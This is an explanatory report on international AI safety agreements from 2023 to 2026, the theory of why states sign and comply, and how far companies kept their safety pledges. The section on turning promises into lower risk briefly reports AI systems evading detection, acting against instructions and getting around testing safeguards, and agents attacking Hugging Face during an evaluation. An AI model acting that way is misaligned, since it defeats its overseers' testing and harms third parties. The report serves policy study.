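# What makes safety agreements between governments take effect: protocols, regulation and sustained cooperation

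## What governments have agreed on AI safety, and how to tell whether an agreement works

International agreements on AI safety set out what governments say they will do, alone or together, about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them (frontier developers). Two dangers recur. People may misuse a model, for instance to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and a model may act in ways its developer cannot control. Governments have issued a series of these agreements since late 2023, and nearly all are voluntary.

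Finding out whether a safety agreement made anyone safer is much harder than counting its signatures, because a government can sign it, do exactly what it promised and leave the danger unchanged.

### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and committed to studying the risks together.

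At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments issued further non-binding statements, including one on cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Sixteen companies separately made voluntary promises there, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger.

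The same month, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the other texts in this list, it is binding, but only on states that ratify it.

Later summits gave safety less prominence. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, which 58 countries signed but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes China and India. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with another voluntary declaration, much of it about spreading the benefits of AI.

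Control of dangerous models came back to the front in September 2026, with the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September with the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries, by the count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The text itself, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is barely a page long. In it the leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and they make three requests:

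1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see to it that countries in every region can draw on expertise and trusted evaluation.
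3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution. It would set standards, enable verification (gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping its promise) and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The launch signatories were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The list stayed open, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries.

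The countries that did not sign at the launch matter at least as much as those that did. They include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea. France's absence stood out because so many of its European partners had joined. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that not signing is not the same as opposing the principle, and noted that the French minister for AI had not commented.

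Later that week, the United States and China separately announced that they had agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This was a narrow political undertaking, but it involved the two states that matter most, neither of which had joined the Call.

On 9 November 2026, France hosted the signing of its own text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which covers evaluation, accountability and incident reporting. It is separate from the 2025 Paris summit declaration, although the Dutch government published it as a "Paris Declaration". Nine governments and nine companies signed, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Five of the governments, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway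 and the Netherlands, had already backed the September Call. The other four, France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, were not among its launch signatories, but the Paris text cites it as part of the groundwork. Germany and Spain signed in September but not in Paris. The companies that signed the Paris text include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google.

### Declarations, protocols and binding agreements

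Almost everything above is a declaration, a joint statement in which governments set out aims or promises without creating a legal duty. Governments sometimes say this explicitly. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which British and Norwegian ministers signed on 12 November 2026, ends by stating that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". It also calls the two governments "Participants", whereas British drafters keep the word "Parties" for treaties.

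A binding agreement creates duties under international law for the states that consent to it, but does not guarantee that anyone will enforce them. States usually consent by ratification, a formal act that comes after signature and often needs a parliament's approval, so a state can sign a treaty without being bound by it.

A protocol is a detailed agreement on who must do what, when and how. Governments often add one to a more general agreement, as they added the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which sets limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, to a convention of 1985 that had set hardly any. The Montreal Protocol is binding, but a protocol need not be. Two AI safety institutes could agree to send each other any alarming test result within 24 hours, name the officials on each side, and give the arrangement no legal force at all. (The "safety protocols" in the September Call are something else again,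 namely procedures that a company writes for itself.)

An agreement can therefore have legal force without being precise, or be precise without having legal force. A ratified treaty may oblige states to do little more than "promote" something, while a voluntary protocol may be precise enough to leave no doubt about whether a given official did what was asked on a given day. The Paris Call falls between these two examples. Its signatories "commit" to a number of things, but the text has no provision for ratification, and companies signed it alongside states. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that it lacks teeth.

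### From a promise to a lower risk

Governments mostly do not build frontier models, so their promises affect safety indirectly. For an agreement to reduce a danger, governments must make commitments to each other, each government must act on them at home, companies must change what they do in response, and that change must lower the risk. The September Call's request for mandatory testing before release would have to go through each of these steps.

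An agreement can fail because its signatories promise too little. In the Call, leaders call on companies to accept "mandatory" testing, but only a legislature or a regulator can make testing mandatory, and no signatory commits to passing such a law. Most frontier developers are also headquartered in the United States or China, whose leaders did not sign. A state without developers still has some leverage if it chooses to use it, since it can make testing a condition of selling a model on its territory.

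Even if every relevant government makes the promise, some may not carry it out at home. The prime minister who signed may lose an election, or parliament may reject the bill. A law may pass but leave the job of checking the tests to an office with four staff and no computers powerful enough to run them. For a year or two, it is hard to tell from abroad whether a government has changed its mind or is just slow.

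Even if the law passes and the office has its staff, a company can meet the letter of the rule and change very little. It might test the model it sells but not the stronger one its engineers use every day. It might give outside evaluators three days with a restricted version and claim this was "sufficient access", a phrase the Call leaves undefined. Or it could release the model first in a country without the rule.

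A company may also do everything required of it without reducing the risk, because the tests miss the danger. The leaders themselves mention AI systems that get around testing safeguards. At a UN Security Council meeting two days after the Call, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Testing before release also doesn't prevent harm during the test itself. At the same meeting, Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, described a July attack on his company that involved an autonomous AI agent. The independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation.

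All four steps are less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. If each had, hypothetically, a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). An agreement can therefore fall short even when nobody has acted in bad faith.

When companies sign an agreement themselves, as they did in Seoul and again in the Paris Call, they can act on it without waiting for a national law. But if no law backs the agreement, a company that changes its mind may lose little more than some reputation. An incident channel between two governments need not change how anyone builds a model, but it is of little use if companies do not tell their governments when something has gone wrong.

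### Compliance, depth and effectiveness

People who ask whether an agreement "worked" may have any of three things in mind, and it is worth keeping them apart.

Compliance is behaviour that matches the terms of an agreement, whatever the reason for it. A state that would have behaved that way anyway complies as fully as one that made a painful change. Compliance also depends on a text clear enough for a state to break. The September Call includes a request that governments "further develop and coordinate common standards", but it is hard to say what would fall short of that, since one meeting a year might be enough.

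An agreement's depth is how far a state must depart, to comply, from what it would have done anyway. Its effectiveness is the difference between what happens under the agreement and what would have happened without it.

Perfect compliance with an agreement doesn't show that it changed what developers do, as a hypothetical case illustrates. Ten states each have one frontier developer, and every developer already spends 14 days testing a new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The states sign Agreement A, which requires at least 10 days. Every state complies and the signatories publish a report celebrating their perfect record, but no developer changes its testing. If the states instead sign Agreement B, which requires 28 days, and six get their developers to 28 while the other four reach only 20, then four states violate the agreement even though every developer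 tests for longer than before.

| | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing without the agreement | 14 | 14 |
| Days required | 10 | 28 |
| Days after signing | 14 in all ten states | 28 in six states, 20 in four |
| States that comply | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Depth, in days | 0 | 14 |
| Average effect, in days | 0 | 10.8 |

Let *b* be the days of testing without the agreement, *r* the days it requires and *a* the days actually done under it. A state complies if *a* is at least *r*. The depth is *r* − *b*, or zero if *r* is below *b*. The effect is *a* − *b*. Ranking the two agreements by compliance would put A well ahead, though A had no effect. Under B, even the four states that broke the rule added six days each.

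A deeper agreement is not always better. If Agreement B had required 200 days of testing, the states might have ignored it or refused to sign. Days of testing are also only a proxy for lower risk. If the extra testing finds no new dangers, or nobody acts on those it finds, Agreement B has changed behaviour without reducing the risk.

Nobody can observe *b*, what would have happened without the agreement, once the agreement exists. Using behaviour before the signing as a substitute can make an agreement look more or less effective than it was. Suppose testing rises from 14 days to 20 after an agreement. If insurers had been about to demand 20 days anyway, the agreement contributed nothing. If testing instead falls from 14 days to 10 because the developers are racing each other, the agreement looks like a failure, but it added 5 days if they would otherwise have cut testing to 5. Showing that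 an agreement worked therefore requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened anyway, not just with what came before.

Researchers try to estimate what would have happened without an agreement, often by comparing states that joined with states that did not. The simplest method subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members over the same years. This gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is doubtful because states tend to join agreements they find easy to keep. For example, a comparison of Finland with the United States would reflect where frontier developers have their offices more than any effect of the September Call. The subtraction can also hide a real effect, because a company that sells one model worldwide may adopt the strictest country's rule everywhere, which changes the non-members too.

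These difficulties are severe for AI. Few developers build frontier models, the models change within months, and the oldest text in the series dates only from 2023. Agreements on ozone, air pollution, weapons and banking have run for decades across many more countries, so researchers have a better chance of working out what would have happened without them.

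## Why governments sign safety pledges and then change little

Lawyers and economists who study those older agreements have argued for decades about why states sign and then do so little. Part of the reason is that leaders get credit on the day they sign, while the burdens come later and often fall on someone else. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes noted in *On Compliance* (1993) that some states join human rights treaties to appease an audience at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying them out. But they thought this was uncommon, so most weak pledges need another explanation.

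### Shared benefits and private costs

A state that makes its developers hold back a dangerous model loses sales and grows more slowly because of the delay. If the delay prevents an engineered pandemic, every other country escapes it too, including those that did nothing. Each state would therefore prefer that the others restrain their developers, a problem known as free riding.

Inside a country, a court can enforce a contract to share the cost. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains that a state injured by another can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept a punishment. An agreement between states therefore has to enforce itself, which means each member must do better by staying in than by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett worked out the consequences in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*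 (1994) and gave them a simple linear form in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

In the linear version, with hypothetical numbers, 20 identical states each choose whether to restrain their developers. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 10 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 3. If *z* states restrain their developers, each of them gets 3*z* − 10, and each of the others gets 3*z*.

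Suppose each of 20 states can restrain itself by giving up 10 units, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that restrains itself is 7 worse off than if it had not, whatever the others do, so without an agreement no state restrains itself and every state gets 0. Yet one state's restraint gives the 20 states a combined benefit of 60, a net gain of 50 after subtracting the 10 it gives up. If all 20 took part, the total net gain would be 1,000.

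Suppose some states form a coalition and decide together what to do. If the coalition has *k* members, each gets 3*k* − 10 if they all restrain themselves and 0 if none of them does. Restraint therefore benefits them only if there are at least four members, since each would lose 1 in a coalition of three and gain 2 in a coalition of four.

The coalition also stops growing at four members. If one of them left, the other three would give up their restraint and the leaver's payoff would drop from 2 to 0, so it stays. A state outside the coalition gets 12 (4 × 3) without restraining itself. Joining would raise its benefit to 15, but its own restraint would subtract 10 and leave it with 5, so it stays out. Larger coalitions lose members for the same reason. With all 20 states inside, each gets 50, but a state that leaves while the other 19 continue gets 57.

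The four members end up with 2 each, while the sixteen outsiders, who free ride on the members' effort, end up with 12 each, six times as much. The total is 8 + 192 = 200, a fifth of what was possible.

The other 19 states could threaten to quit if any state left, and a state that believed the threat would stay. But if one did leave, the remaining 19 would get 47 each by continuing (19 × 3 − 10) and 0 by stopping, so they would do better to forgive it and continue. Barrett assumes that diplomats can always meet again and drop a punishment that hurts all of them, and most of the pessimism comes from this assumption. If states could commit themselves to the threat, and cared enough about the future, all 20 could cooperate indefinitely. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since governments do sometimes punish others even when it hurts them too.

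The result depends nearly as much on the assumption that every state's restraint adds the same benefit of 3. If a single reckless developer could cause the whole disaster, restraint might bring no benefit until all 20 states took part, and a large one once they did. Any state that left would then lose its own benefit, so the full coalition would hold. Economists have mostly studied particular formulas, and Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions rests on such examples. The calculation also leaves out penalties for outsiders, such as trade restrictions, which can enlarge the coalition.

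Keeping the benefit at 3 and varying only the cost of restraint gives an awkward result:

| Cost of restraint | Stable members | Gain they achieve | Gain if all 20 took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 112 | 1,120 |
| 10 | 4 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 31 | 11 | 319 | 580 |
| 58 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by 3. All states join only in the bottom row, where there is little to gain. Barrett concludes that, in general, states sustain the widest cooperation where they need it least. A long list of signatures on an AI agreement is therefore weak evidence of achievement, and may even mean that the signatories had little at stake.

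### Fear of falling behind

A free rider leaves the burden to others. In a race, a state that holds back also gives its rival a lead. Suppose two states, A and B, are developing the same technology. Getting ahead adds 6 to a state's payoff, falling behind subtracts 6, and each state that races creates a danger that subtracts 4 from both payoffs. Each cell below shows A's payoff and then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
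|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| A races | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and end up at −8, although both would prefer 0.

This depends on how the two governments weigh the lead against the danger. If each racer created a danger of 7 instead of 4, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced (−13 rather than −14). In an intermediate case, the danger stays at 4 and falling behind still means a loss of 6, but getting ahead is worth only 3. A state will then hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, since racing alone would bring it −1, but will race if it doesn't. Reassurance could end the race in this case, but not in the original one, where each side wants to race even if it is certain the other will hold back.

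American leaders' statements mostly fit the original race. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that when Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, he agreed to the AI incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

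The pressure can be resisted. That same September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown and Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back his company's development, though no international agreement required them to. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. But a company can slow down for a few months more easily than a president can tell voters that the country has stopped trying to win.

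### Cheating that nobody sees

Barrett assumes that every state can see what every other state does. Without that, even the coalition of four is unstable. A member that keeps its promise gets 2 a year. If it secretly drops its restraint while the other three keep theirs, it gets 9 a year until they find out and stop too, and then it gets 0. Each year of undetected cheating therefore gains it an extra 7, as much as it would lose in three and a half years without cooperation, so it gains more the longer discovery takes.

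Naval powers were tempted to cheat in the 1920s and 1930s, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited their warships. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to the ones it knew about. AI training runs are harder to observe than cruisers because they take place inside data centres, while a foreign naval attaché can look at a cruiser in harbour.

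If even an honest government suspects that a rival could train a forbidden model unnoticed, it will avoid any promise that would hurt it if the rival cheated. It may still sign a pledge that carries no such risk.

### Wording that fits any conduct

When negotiators can't agree on a point, they often choose wording that each side can interpret in its own way. Chayes and Chayes illustrate the risk with the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences, which allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where it was debatable whether they were still on the edge, and the United States did not object. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought that the earlier silence had encouraged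 it. The Soviet government claimed for years that this radar was a space-tracking station before admitting that it broke the treaty.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Almost any conversation would meet that commitment. The American announcement used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", for the subject, while the Chinese one used "AI". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A government that didn't report a serious incident could say it hadn't considered the incident serious, and nobody could use the text to prove otherwise.

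The September Call is just as loosely worded, and it contains no deadlines.

Detailed rules have drawbacks too, because they create loopholes and go out of date. Chayes and Chayes mention the North Atlantic Treaty as a very general text that has lasted, but its members wanted much the same thing. General wording is riskier between rivals, because each side gains from the interpretation that is least burdensome for itself.

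### Leaders who cannot deliver

A government can keep some promises by controlling its own actions. A state that has agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere only has to refrain from testing them. Chayes and Chayes contrast this with a promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30%, which depends on what other people do because the sulphur comes from power stations and cars. Keeping an AI pledge also depends on what other people do, and most governments that sign one have no frontier developer at home to restrain.

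Suppose that only two of the 20 states in the example have frontier developers, with the same costs and benefits as before. If both restrain them, the world gains a net 100, 50 from each act of restraint. The other 18 states get 6 each without doing anything. But the two that act get 6 − 10 = −4 each, so they won't do it, and the signatures of the other 18 change nothing because those states have no developers to restrain. The result would be different if the two took the danger more seriously and each valued an act of restraint at 6 instead of 3, because both would then come out 2 ahead. The other 18 could also compensate them for the loss.

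This is roughly the position of the leaders behind the September Call. Several of them and their aides regard the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that is driving its growth and stock market, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

Even a government that controls its companies does so only until it loses power. States negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for more than ten years, at first with American sponsorship. Then, as Chayes and Chayes recount, a new administration in Washington found the result unacceptable and derailed it. Something similar may have happened with AI. The United States and the United Kingdom both joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, both changed governments in the following fifteen months, and neither signed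 the Paris declaration of February 2025. The elections may not explain this, since the Paris text also covered other subjects. Still, a new government that wants to abandon a declaration has very little to undo and can simply stop sending people to the meetings.

### The dispute over compliance

Whether governments need help or penalties depends on which of these causes matter most. Chayes and Chayes believe that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They argue that officials follow rules out of habit because they don't have time to rethink every decision, and that negotiators have already shaped the text around their state's interests. They concede that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply, and they treat it as a working assumption.

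Chayes and Chayes argue that when a state falls short of a treaty, the cause is usually unclear text, too little capacity, or not enough time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption, as it required. An expert group concluded that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without technical help. Punishing them would not have produced the figures, and Chayes and Chayes instead recommend clearer rules, technical and financial aid, and patient discussion. They also think a treaty can survive a fair amount of non-compliance, just as American highways still function though the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit.

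Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that it means much, because states choose which treaties to sign. If states pick treaties that require little, they will comply without any threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same small number of mistakes in each, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

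Deeper agreements are harder to keep because each side gains more by cheating on them. In one model of two states that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the numbers chosen for the model, but whenever each side gains by cheating, deeper agreements need stronger punishment.

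To test this, Downs and colleagues looked for deep agreements that states had kept without enforcement, and found few. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 allowed the two superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, much as they already planned to. Where governments did cut trade barriers deeply, they gave the World Trade Organization a much stronger power to authorise retaliation than its predecessor had. Downs and colleagues also examined the motives behind known violations. Rich, competent European governments subsidised wheat flour and pasta to help their farmers, breaking trade rules that everyone understood.

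The paper's evidence has weaknesses. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for punishment. The paper argues that the cuts may not have been as deep as they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing. That may be right, but anyone who can revise the baseline afterward can explain away almost any counterexample. The paper also counts the Montreal Protocol as shallow, partly because most of the reductions came before ratification. But companies that expected binding limits had a reason to start early, in which case the treaty deserves some of the credit. The paper's examples of violations were chosen as counterexamples, so they don't show how common deliberate cheating is.

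Both sides sometimes cite the same success as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged many times the limit. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners installed them despite the expense. Scholars in the Chayes tradition treat this as a model case because an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The easier inspection and the heavier penalty began at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which of them led owners to comply.

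Barrett thinks the two sides have missed the bigger obstacle, which is getting states to join. Customary international law requires states to comply with the treaties they join, but no rule requires them to join. In his calculation, the coalition stops at four members even though they all comply. He adds that a threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving will also stop it from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. His objection is a strong one for AI, since neither clearer wording nor tougher penalties for signatories would have brought the United States or China into the September Call.

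### Testing both accounts on the AI pledges

So far, the AI pledges seem to require little change from governments. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the US–China dialogue as covering model testing and serious incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

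Chayes and Chayes would answer that agreements often start with general pledges. States took two years to get from the ozone convention to the Montreal Protocol, in which they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals. European states took six years to get from the general convention of 1979 to the first limits on sulphur. The AI summits began in November 2023, so they are already behind the ozone schedule but would have until late 2029 to match the sulphur one. However, six years may be too long to wait for limits on frontier models, even if it was tolerable for acid rain.

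Lack of capacity is a weaker excuse in AI than it was in ozone reporting. The states with the fewest experts mostly have no frontier developers, while the United States and China have plenty of experts and developers. Chayes and Chayes warn, though, that wealth doesn't guarantee a working regulator. Tolerating a few violations also looks less sensible when one could do catastrophic harm. Vague wording fits both accounts, because drafters may have been in a hurry or governments may have wanted a text they couldn't break.

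Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. Two governments could specify which incidents require an alert, and within how many hours, without adding any penalty. If alerts then arrived on time, even for embarrassing incidents, that would support Chayes and Chayes's side of the argument. Richer states could fund testing staff and computing power for an AI safety institute that lacked them, then see whether it ever told a national champion to delay a release.

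Comparing easy and expensive promises within the same pledge would also help. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, while holding back a finished model as a competitor launches its own could lose a company a lot of money. If signatories keep both kinds of promise about equally well when the wording is clear, self-interest explains little. If they publish the framework but release the model anyway, Downs and colleagues are probably right. The companies' record since 2023 already allows part of this comparison.

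## How far the AI safety pledges made since 2023 have been kept

Companies made most of the AI safety pledges that outsiders can check, so the record since 2023 mostly shows how far companies have kept their word. Governments mainly pledged to study the risks and talk to each other. They have done some of this, though they might have done much of it without the pledges.

### The White House commitments of 2023

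The best-measured pledge is a national one. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models from theft and report publicly on what the models could do.

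In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies had kept the eight commitments by dividing them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

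The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but having people whose job is to test models and write up the results probably mattered more than signing early. Six of the first seven also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, and Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024.

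The worst result concerned model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for protecting their weights, and the average was 17%. (One sentence in the paper gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the scores of the individual companies.)

Results for single indicators varied even more:

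| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Take part in a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk on the list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
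| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises in the top rows require little of companies. When a company describes what its model can do, it also advertises the model, and every company earned the point for the forum promise by joining a consortium at the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. These results roughly fit the prediction by Downs and colleagues that compliance will be high where a promise requires little change.

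One result fits their account less well. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, which costs a large company very little, yet half of them scored zero on that commitment and the average was 34%. A company that offers a reward has good reason to publicise it, because nobody will claim one they haven't heard of, so the companies that published nothing about a reward probably didn't offer one. They may not have got round to it, or they may not have wanted strangers probing their products.

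### What public disclosures cannot show

A score of zero is much harder to interpret for weight security. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company may protect its weights well without saying so, because describing its security measures would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that for each security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more.

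A point in the scoring isn't proof of good conduct either. The companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got those points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, since the White House text didn't say how much protection was enough.

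The text also left room for argument about which models it covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released a new model and argued that the commitments did not cover it. The September version partly fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

The scores are an even weaker measure of whether the pledges changed what companies did, because they have no baseline. OpenAI published the results of outside red-teaming alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it pledged to do such testing. The researchers' automated search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of that year, so a practice older than the pledge could still earn a point. Some companies may have scored well without doing anything new, while others may have scored badly despite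 large improvements they kept private. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

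By March 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul pledge had published safety frameworks, according to the evaluator METR. Later counts are weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because California and the EU have since started to require similar documents by law.

The timing of five companies' safety frameworks is the best evidence that a voluntary AI pledge changed what companies did. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just issued frameworks. All five had gone almost nine months after the Seoul pledge without one, then published within about a week of the deadline. Some might have written a framework eventually, but it is hard to see why all five would have finished in the same week without the pledge.

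The promise to publish a safety framework required little or nothing new from the developers that published first. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may have led it to publish sooner.

The frameworks also differ a good deal in what they require of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly defined their thresholds by what a model can do, such as whether it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This test makes it harder to justify stopping a release, because it requires showing that an attacker could not have succeeded with other tools. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, and it applied to future models that the company was not yet developing.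 The company said it would publish a final version within three months, but did not do so until August.

Counting frameworks gives all of these equal weight. Publishing a framework was the easy part of the Seoul promise, yet eight of the twenty signatories were missing from METR's count.

### Late reports and weaker promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short document, but outside experts complained that it contained too little to judge the risks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

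Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British AI safety institute, had examined the model. It had earlier said that the March version was "experimental" and that a report would come with the full release. The Seoul text asks companies to be open about how they carry out their promises but sets no deadline. In the 2023 White House text, companies promised reports for significant new public releases, which seems to cover a model that anyone could use, whatever Google called it. Google probably broke the spirit of both promises, but whether it broke the letter depends on what counts as a release, and nobody was responsible for deciding that.

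Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and presented it as one of the best models in the world. It published the model's safety document only the following month.

Companies can also change their pledges. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier framework had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but the new version no longer commits it to do so unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if it stopped alone while less careful developers continued. In exchange, it promised more detailed public reports on risk.

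Anthropic's argument may well be right, but each of the two states in the race could make the same argument for refusing to hold back alone. The Seoul commitments could not prevent either revision, because the companies set their own thresholds and can change them. A company can therefore weaken its framework and still keep its promise by following the weaker version.

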